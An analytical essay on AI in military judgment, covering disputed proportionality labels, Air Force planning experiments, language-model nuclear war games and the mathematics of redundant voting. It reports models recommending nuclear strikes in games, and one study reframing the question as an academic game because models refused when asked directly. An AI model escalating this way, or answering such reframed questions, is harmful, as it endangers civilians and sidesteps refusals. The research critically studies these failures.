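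Those houses raise the question of proportionality. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Bohrer writes in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels* that reasonable commanders often weigh the two differently even when the facts are fairly clear, and that the law deliberately sets a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule. People also disagree about what to count. Experts at a meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discussed whether to include mental harm. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child must weigh more than the same harm to an adult.

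*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment that measured how far apart such judgments are. The participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read about attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a fairly small air base, and were told that no less harmful method would work. They could answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of deaths that they named. The table gives the median number named, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

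| Group | Headquarters | Small air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

The academics and officers understood the principle. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they allowed more civilian deaths for the more valuable target. Most also accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target (91% of the academics and 97% of the officers). But among the academics who gave a number for the headquarters, a quarter set the limit at 50 deaths or fewer, and another quarter set it at 500 or more. Officers with combat experience answered much like those without it. Nationality mattered more. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones.

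The participants each read a short description and answered alone. A commander would know far more about the target and could consult a legal adviser, which might bring answers closer together. Still, in *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) doubt that the principle reliably protects civilians even when both sides try to obey it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody can say how many deaths a given amount of military value permits. A programmer would need that number, but the experts could not supply it.

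### Training on disputed answers

Suppose engineers train a network to mark planned attacks as "excessive" or "not excessive", using the majority opinion as the label. The answers in the experiment imply that, among those who named a number, most academics would permit an attack on the headquarters that would kill 100 civilians and most officers would forbid it, so the label would depend on whom the engineers hired to judge the attacks.

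They could instead train the network on everyone's answers. The usual penalty for each answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that answer. If 60% of labellers say "not excessive", the network minimises its average penalty by giving that answer a probability of 0.6. When labellers make mistakes about launchers, more careful work can recover the true answer. Here, though, 0.6 accurately describes a divided group, and more labels would only measure the division more precisely.

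Training on results instead of opinions brings other problems. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* notes that the results of military decisions often come late. Sometimes they never come. If soldiers hold fire and a vehicle drives away, they may never learn whether it was hostile. Even after a strike, they can't see what would have happened if they had waited.

Plans are harder to grade than single shots. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, notes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. A program trained by rewarding every plan that led to victory would therefore learn partly from luck. The luck would average out over thousands of comparable campaigns, but no army has that many.

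The aim can also change during a war. In the first week an army may want a bridge destroyed to stop the enemy, and in the sixth it may want the same bridge intact for its own advance. The photograph of the bridge is unchanged but the right action has reversed, so the early examples now train the system to choose the wrong one. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the system the current aim as an input, but only if someone can state that aim. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* describes the goals of wars as ambiguous, contested and changing. It adds that military organisations tend to fall back on measuring their own performance.

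American forces in Vietnam counted enemy dead as a measure of progress. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) reports that units exaggerated the count to please their superiors and that it was a poor guide to the enemy's determination. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success. A machine told to maximise it would have pursued a perfectly clear goal to no purpose. Clear judgment is therefore not enough for a good decision, because the payoffs can be precise but wrong.

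Unclear aims also undermine attempts to prove that software is correct. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence. He objected that nobody could write down exactly what the system had to do. Lindsay's article quotes him on a proof of correctness: "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it."

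### Can a machine predict judgment?

Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2019 that only people can judge, because an AI had no way to work out a person's payoffs except by simple experiments in closed settings. Developers of language models now routinely do something close to this. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. A common method sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

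1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. If people prefer A four times in five, the scores should differ by ln 4, or about 1.4. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They can also write down principles and have a model compare answers, or revise its own, in the light of them.

This is a serious objection to the premise that judgment in war is too unclear for machines. If a model can infer a person's values from a few thousand of their choices, nobody has to fill in all 2.1 million payoffs, and judgment would be one more thing to predict.

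The Pentagon has tried a version of this. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions with no single right answer, on which two experienced leaders might disagree. Its first phase dealt with triage, deciding which casualties to treat first when there are too few medics. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says traditional systems usually optimise one measure, such as the chance of survival. The programme instead built algorithms to match how trusted people make decisions. Turek (2024), of DARPA, describes a score for how closely an algorithm matches a person, and defines trust as the person's willingness to delegate hard decisions to it.

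*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay's slides on the results, reports that closer alignment with the individual predicts more trust. Matching the individual also avoids assuming that all medics agree. But people may be most willing to delegate to software that shares their mistakes, so their trust cannot show that its decisions are good.

Imitation also requires examples of good judgment in similar cases. A military hospital can collect many triage decisions. There are far fewer records of commanders deciding whether to sacrifice a battalion to hold a port, and those commanders did not always decide well. So if judgment can be predicted, much of the problem of unclear judgment becomes a problem of scarce data. This helps with common decisions on which people agree, but not with rare ones.

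Changing the method does not remove disagreement either. If 60% of labellers prefer one answer and 40% the other, the reward model will score the first slightly higher. A system that always chooses the higher-scoring answer will then give the majority's answer every time, so a close division of opinion will look to users like a settled policy.

Written principles leave similar gaps. "Avoid excessive harm to civilians" does not specify how much harm is excessive, or whether a child counts for more than an adult. Whoever picks the labellers or writes the examples will settle these questions, perhaps without noticing. Armies expect a commander to answer for these choices, before a court martial if necessary. A model might correctly forecast that a colonel would have approved a strike, but the colonel has still not approved it. This objection is mostly about who has the authority to approve a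 strike, and it gives no reason to think the forecast is wrong.

Human commanders are not a very reliable standard. The experiment suggests that the officer on duty could determine whether an attack that would kill 100 civilians goes ahead. A machine with one fixed threshold would treat similar cases the same way, and lawyers could examine the threshold before anyone used it. But a badly chosen threshold would be wrong in every attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people judge badly in war, citing a large literature on the psychology of political decisions. Unclear judgment is therefore evidence that decisions in war are hard to make well, but not that people make them better than machines.

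It also matters less in many tactical tasks, such as shooting down a missile or staying on a target that a person has chosen, because an engineer can write down their aims. Lindsay similarly explains that the military AI already in service works where the problem is stable and well defined. For now, the case for keeping judgment with people is strongest where experts disagree about what an outcome is worth. In Georgia Tech's account of the research, Lindsay leaves open when machines will take over judgment and whether parts of it are impossible to automate.

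### Reasoning to the best explanation

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, give a different reason for keeping machines out of command, based on a distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction draws a general conclusion from many cases. Abduction starts with a few puzzling facts and looks for the best explanation, as a doctor does with symptoms.

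Suppose an enemy moves bridging equipment to a river. If a crossing followed 45 of 50 earlier moves like this, an officer can infer by induction that another is likely. But suppose the officer also notices that the enemy's artillery has stayed behind and that the lorries drove up in daylight with their lights on. The best explanation may then be that the enemy wants to be seen and will attack somewhere else.

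Hunter and Bowen argue that command depends on abduction while machine learning is inductive, and that neither more data nor more computing power can turn one into the other. Their claim about command is plausible. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, calls abduction the most common kind of inference in intelligence work. American agencies have also wanted machines that can reason this way. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes a project to build software that would generate alternative explanations of events from conflicting and possibly deceptive reports. A company working on the problem said at the time that no such system existed at scale.

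The second part is weaker, because the way a network learns does not determine what kind of reasoning it can do afterwards. A network can learn from examples to do arithmetic, which is deductive. Similarly, a language model trained on medical cases, detective stories and military histories can generate explanations for the lorries' headlights, though experiments are needed to test whether they are good ones. Hunter and Bowen wrote about "narrow" AI and dismissed general AI as science fiction, so their argument based on how machines learn needs more support now that one model can handle many kinds of problem.

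Pfaff argues that supporting abduction is one of the most valuable things AI can do for a commander. In his hypothetical example, software detects a group of armoured vehicles that is too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They have the system search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and it updates its assessment as evidence arrives. The example shows how soldiers and software might divide the work, but it is not a test of such a system, and the soldiers think of the explanations themselves.

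In their notes, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complicated enough to contain such problems, and war is surely no simpler. But the proof rules out only a method that always works, which generals don't have either. It does not rule out a program that plays the game well.

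Inferring the enemy's plan by abduction is also mostly prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. If Hunter and Bowen are right, machines will be bad at working out what is happening, which is separate from the problem of judging what outcomes are worth. If they are wrong, a machine may correctly estimate a 90% chance that the bridging equipment is a feint. The commander must still decide whether to move troops away from the river, and that depends on how bad it would be to lose the crossing.

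## How AI systems do on military planning and decision tasks

If a commander decides to give up a river crossing, someone who knows the roads and the fuel supply can check whether software's plan for moving the troops would work, but nobody can check in the same way whether the crossing was worth giving up. The US Air Force has tested planning software on problems whose answers experts can check. Most experiments on decisions about what is worth doing are war games played by language models.

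### Planning against the clock

In 2025 the Air Force began DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Each of the first three covered one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Software teams wrote tools for that step, and military crews tried them in a simulation. In the first experiment, according to ExecutiveGov, crews worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. However, the crews would probably have done better on the second scenario with any software, because they had just practised a similar one.

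The task in the second experiment, in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six company teams and one military team took part. The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

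In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the project, said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But he said the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. In one example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, software proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.

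Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, was more positive in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He said the software made errors about as often as people did, after only two weeks of development. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. A single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of the errors had the same cause.

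Checking this many plans takes time. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. If 70% are valid, an officer who spends a minute on each plan needs five hours to find the 90 that aren't. The tools ranked their recommendations, so the officer could start at the top, but a tool that doesn't account for cloud will rank an infrared-guided weapon as highly on a cloudy day as on a clear one.

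### The 97% result

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and software planned whole courses of action, such as how to protect a disabled navy ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

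The Air Force graded the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) identifies the graders, defines "viable and tactically valid" or gives the number of plans. Neither source reports whether the graders knew which plans came from software.

Comparing the best machine with typical human performance overstates the machine's advantage. If all seven tools were equally good, with 90% of their plans valid in the long run, and each produced 30 plans, the top score would usually reach about 97% by luck alone. That much luck cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score lower next time.

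Ohlund himself explained much of the gap. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training, and one participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile statistics. People under pressure forgot parts of them, while the software retained everything. The company behind the best tool had also tidied the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can apply a supplied set of facts faster and more completely than people who are new to them. It is weaker evidence of how the software would compare with an experienced staff using its own data.

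The simulation could not fully represent weather either, so human controllers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Two months earlier, some tools had also failed to account for weather.

A valid course of action is also only part of an executable plan. The Air Force's model of the process has 13 steps, and this experiment tested one. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, failures were independent and nobody corrected them, all 13 steps would succeed about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

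In May 2026, in an experiment called MASH, the Air Force linked tools from different companies to identify what crews could do about a target, match weapons to it, and add supporting aircraft and other help. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes airmen and Space Force personnel acting as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve the software, but it is a poor way to measure performance because the evaluators help shape the product they are judging. One captain said his team completed five or six tasks with the tool in the time one used to take. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund reported faster decisions but gave no accuracy figure, and the analysis was still under way.

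Another experiment that summer changed the rules of engagement while the simulation was running. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Ohlund as saying that the programme is moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to struggle with such problems. The Air Force's account contains no performance figures. Future experiments of this kind will need a different way of scoring decisions, because "valid" is a poor description of a choice on which competent officers disagree.

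### War games played by language models

Researchers began publishing war games played by language models in 2024. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarises one that used five models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback. The models are now several generations old.

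In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from actions that ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

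At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently under a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to both rivals. In games with a time limit it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario.

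Models also forecast their opponents' moves in the games. They did this fairly well in open-ended games but did not anticipate GPT-5.2's change of behaviour near a deadline. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited this record in predicting a conventional attack. On the nineteenth turn, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had interpreted the earlier turns correctly, but they were a poor guide to a turn on which restraint meant certain defeat, and a human analyst could have made the same mistake.

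News reports of all-out nuclear war in these games can mislead. It happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, which the simulation then raised to the maximum. Payne had programmed such accidents to imitate miscommunication and technical failure, with a 5–15% chance for each nuclear-level action.

### What the rules reward

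In Payne's simulation, the side that chooses the more forceful action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions include no separate penalty for civilian deaths. A model that escalates may therefore be playing the game well. The concessions that no model chose would have lost territory under the same rules.

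In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory without retaliation. The instructions omit civilians and ethics and state that Alpha's leaders expect to win. Each model ran 30 times in each of three situations and four languages. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended launching at least 83% of the time in every situation and language, even when Alpha was certain to win without launching.

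Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied more. When the two countries were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In Japanese, the model often wrote about moral cost and millions of lives, although the instructions mentioned neither. In the English runs where Alpha was winning, the model launched in one of the 13 where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not.

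This result bears on the argument that judgment in war is too unclear to specify in advance. When the instructions leave out a payoff, the model may pursue only the stated goal, or it may also apply values from its training. Here that depended partly on language, which no commander would consider a reason to destroy a country.

### From the game to a crisis

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to the alarm that such experiments have caused. According to *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), they argue that a war game is useful because it exposes how people think when they are uncertain, short of time and under pressure from institutions, not because it calculates the best move. A game without people cannot show this, though it may reveal something about software.

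There is also no record of real nuclear wars to check the results against. In other fields, a researcher could test a simulation by seeing whether it reproduced past cases. But past nuclear crises all ended without nuclear use, and Payne notes that this might reflect luck as well as restraint.

A model may also behave differently when it treats a question as real. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A launch rate of 93% in the game therefore cannot be the rate at which the same model would recommend a launch to a general who asked directly. However, a planning tool might describe real decisions as abstract options and scores, which would make them somewhat resemble the game.

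AI models do not always escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. League and Dawson had expected escalation, but the models held nuclear demonstrations and stopped short of war. League and Dawson conclude that the source of AI escalation is still unknown and could be the models, the scenario, the list of available actions or the scoring rules.

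War games can still refute general claims about safety. If a developer claims that a model never recommends nuclear use, one game in which it does disproves the claim. A game with a deadline can also show that a model that seemed restrained in tests without one does not always stay restrained. To estimate how often a model would give dangerous advice in a real crisis, researchers would need a set of scenarios that matches the mix of crises that actually occur, and nobody knows that mix.

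### Asking the same question again

Consistency is easier to measure because it does not require a right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt five times. The researchers shuffled the options each time and left some randomness in the models' word choice, as is normal for chatbots.

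The escalation scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The five answers to each prompt all matched only 43% of the time. Answers are consistent for some prompts and closer to random for others. If every prompt were alike, the 43% rate would mean that a model gave its usual answer about 85% of the time, and that two officers who asked the same question would get different advice about one time in four.

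The share of answers that included a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Replacing one supplier's model with another's could therefore change the advice a staff receives on the same question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be sensible, since countries differ, but Jensen and colleagues say they cannot judge this from their design. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices in three of the models.

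Touchent found a larger effect from an instruction that most users would think harmless. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, the language of the prompt, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93% in the scenario where Alpha was already winning. When the model was told to reason in Japanese, with the same English prompt, the rate was 37%. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

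Developers could make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time by removing the randomness from its choice of words. This would mostly hide the problem, because a slight rewording could still change the answer. Consistency also doesn't show that a model's decisions are good. The most consistent models were the ones that launched in almost every one of Touchent's runs. Officers who judged how many civilian deaths an attack could justify also gave widely different numbers, although that experiment compared different people and did not ask the same officer five times.

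In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, the models hardly ever admitted to not knowing, as a careful adviser sometimes would. Each model gave 47,570 responses. GLM failed to answer most often, with just over 200 responses that contained no valid choice and five refusals, together less than 0.5% of its total. This rate is low partly because the instructions required a choice from a list. It also does not measure how often models guess wrongly about facts, because the scenarios have no correct answers. But since the models almost always answer, a user cannot judge how firm a recommendation is from the fact that the model gave one. A user who asks the same question five times can at least find out whether the recommendation changes.

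Invented facts are less of a danger when people supply the facts. The organisers of the third DASH experiment looked for invented facts and found none, but they had given every tool a briefing with checked data. A model that has to estimate an enemy commander's intentions has no such data to work from.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove safeguards that limited military use of its Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic said in a public statement that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Amodei argued that supplying AI systems for such weapons would endanger American troops and civilians. According to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*,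 he added that these weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today".

Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In the statement, he called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and said fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted.

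The Pentagon responded by maintaining its demand. Hegseth could be right that delay is the greater risk even if Amodei is right about how often the models fail, but comparing the harm from failures with the harm from delay requires an estimate of the failure rate.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). By his account, his forces were not using language models in the way Amodei warned against. But he did not address whether the models would be reliable enough without a person making those decisions.

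The planning experiments and war games do not settle the dispute, because none put a language model in control of a weapon. They do suggest why human review matters, since even the best DASH tool produced about three unworkable plans in every hundred. An officer with time to read the plans can reject the unworkable ones, but a machine acting alone would try to carry them out. Until testers have run the thousands of realistic trials needed to show that false engagements are rare, Amodei's conclusion is the safer basis for a decision about language models. It does not automatically apply to the much narrower software that guides a drone towards a target a person has chosen.

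### Tasks with evidence and tasks with only games

The best evidence that AI systems perform well is for short, well-defined planning steps in which they are given the data, such as matching weapons to targets and working out which aircraft must support a strike. This evidence comes from simulations that the Air Force designed and scored.

Some evidence also comes from working headquarters. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in a US Army corps in 2022, 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's first trial of the system, in 2020, had not gone especially well, so the improvement took time. The staffing figures don't measure how accurately the corps chose targets.

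Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect similar savings in supplying artillery with ammunition and in planning air operations, which now takes 72 hours. The systems they describe for these tasks do not exist yet. They consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because much of the data is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. But these tasks are promising for testing AI, since a planner can check, for example, whether the shells would arrive on time.

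The evidence on how models decide whether to escalate, threaten nuclear use or accept a loss to end a war consists of games and questionnaires. The same is true of the evidence on using a model to play the enemy. Wolfe (2026) examined that use in *Playing the Adversary*, with a simulated NATO crisis in the Arctic. A model in that role should behave as the enemy plausibly would, so even a reckless move may be a good one, although the same move would be dangerous coming from a model used as an adviser.

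## When redundancy makes up for unreliable parts

The best planning tool in the Air Force's experiments still produced about three unworkable plans in a hundred, and target recognition often does worse. The redundancy reply is that armies can get reliable results from such parts by using several at once.

### Von Neumann's proof

The reply has a mathematical proof behind it. When computers still ran on vacuum tubes that kept burning out, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to build a machine that rarely fails out of parts that fail at random. (The lectures appeared in print in 1956.) The basic part is a voting device with three inputs, which puts out whatever signal at least two of them carry. Three identical machines work on the same data and send their results to the device. If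 each machine is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, and the voting device itself fails with probability *ε*, the final output is wrong with probability

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

The second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. If each machine is wrong 10% of the time and the voting device fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Combining three such groups with another vote lowers the error rate to 1.4%, and a third round of voting, which brings the total to 27 machines, lowers it to 1.1%. More rounds hardly help, because the last voting device still fails 1% of the time.

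Repeated voting works only if the voting device fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, the output becomes increasingly random. Von Neumann's construction for any machine requires devices that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and it triples the number of parts with each step in the machine's longest chain of operations.

A second method avoids this explosion by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal. A "yes" counts only if at least 93% of the wires carry it, and extra devices restore the agreement when it weakens. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction about 3% of the time, and bundles of 5,000 only a few times in a million. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours without an error.

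That was impractical in 1952, but copying software costs almost nothing. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends a vote among AI models with different designs or training data. Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of an ordinary program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the approach again.

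Von Neumann recognised two weak points in the proof. It requires errors to stay randomly spread among the wires, because otherwise they may build up instead of cancelling out. It also gives each part a constant failure rate, which he called "an unrealistic assumption" because the rate may change with the inputs, the surroundings and time. Both weaknesses matter more for AI in war than they did for vacuum tubes. Two tubes usually burn out at different moments, but if a program misreads a snow-covered tank, a second copy will make the same mistake at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* draws the same distinction between hardware that wears out, where failures are largely independent, and faults in a program's design, where independence cannot be assumed.

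### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose *n* programs, with *n* odd, vote on whether a vehicle is a launcher, and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the rest. If the voting device never fails, the chance that the majority is wrong is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* programs are wrong. With three voters this is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each is wrong 10% of the time, three voters are wrong 2.8% of the time and five are wrong 0.9% of the time. Nobody has improved any of the programs, and the error rate has fallen by more than nine-tenths.

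Suppose 30% of each program's errors have a shared cause, such as fog. Every program is then wrong on 3% of the pictures. On the rest, each errs independently about 7.2% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. A majority vote of three programs is wrong 0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.072² − 2 × 0.072³), or about 4.4% of the time. With five programs the figure is 3.3%, and adding more can't bring it below 3%.

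*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. If some situations make each voter more likely wrong than right, a large enough committee will get those situations wrong. The paper also shows that if the correlation between voters' errors is *γ*, the vote share of *n* voters varies as much as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent voters. By this measure, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In the fog example, the correlation is about 0.28, so a committee of any size is equivalent to fewer than four.

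Shared causes need not be all-or-nothing. Some pictures are a little harder for every program and some are much harder. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the lowest error rate that voting can reach when a shared difficulty of this kind follows a bell curve:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*)/√*ρ*).

Here *α* is each voter's accuracy, *ρ* measures how strongly the difficulty is shared, and Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For voters that are right 90% of the time, the error rate has a floor of 3.5% if *ρ* is 0.5 and 7.6% if *ρ* is 0.8. In the second case, even an unlimited number of voters would remove only about a quarter of the errors.

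Voting makes errors more likely when each program is wrong more often than it is right. After a distribution shift like the one that degraded the Air Force's missile detector, each voter might be wrong 75% of the time. The same formula then gives an error rate of 84% for three voters and 90% for five.

| Voters | 10% errors, independent | 10% errors, 30% of them shared | 75% errors, independent |
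|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 90% |
| No limit | 0% | 3% | 100% |

Agreement among the programs should reassure an officer only if each program is usually right. If three independent programs each err 10% of the time (second column), a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If each errs 75% of the time (last column), a unanimous answer is wrong 96% of the time. The officer sees three programs agreeing in both cases and can't tell from the vote which case it is.

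### When one success is enough

Redundancy can also help without a vote, as when five drones attack one launcher and a single hit may be enough. If each drone has a 30% chance of hitting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This is the best argument for large numbers of cheap weapons, because five mediocre drones can be as likely to hit a target as one excellent missile, perhaps for less money.

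The same multiplication applies to mistakes. If each of five drones has a 2% chance of striking the wrong target, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

Adding drones also raises the chance of a hit and the risk of a false engagement at different rates. The fifth drone matters only if the first four missed, so it adds 7 percentage points to the chance of a hit, but it adds as much risk of a false engagement as the first drone did. If a commander considers a false engagement four times as bad as destroying the launcher is good, the fifth drone adds 0.072 to the expected value and subtracts 0.08, so four drones are better than five. Launching up to five drones one at a time and stopping after a hit keeps the 83% chance of success and cuts the risk of a false engagement to about 5%. This requires time and a reliable way to tell whether a drone has hit.

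A shared cause of failure can weaken a salvo as much as it weakens a vote. Suppose the enemy jams half the attacks, and the 30% hit rate is an average of 60% without jamming and zero with it. Five drones then succeed in only 49% of attacks, and adding more cannot raise that above 50%. Drones that steer themselves remove this shared cause.

### When all must agree

A cautious designer may want a weapon to fire only if every detector identifies a target. The launcher detector in the earlier example found 90 of 100 launchers and wrongly flagged 198 of 9,900 other vehicles. The table shows how three such detectors would perform if their errors were independent.

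| Rule | Launchers flagged, of 100 | Other vehicles flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Any one of three | 99.9 | 582 | 15% |
| At least two of three | 97 | 12 | 89% |
| All three | 73 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms and meets even the stricter 99% threshold in the earlier strike calculation, but it misses 27 launchers instead of 10. Accepting a flag from any one of the three suits a search in which analysts will check every flag.

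These figures depend heavily on the detectors making independent errors. Suppose 30% of each detector's false alarms come from something that fools all three, such as a type of fuel tanker with a launcher's outline. About 59 tankers then pass the all-agree rule. Its precision falls from 99.9%, which looked safe enough for a weapon, to about 55%, so nearly half of its attacks would be wrong.

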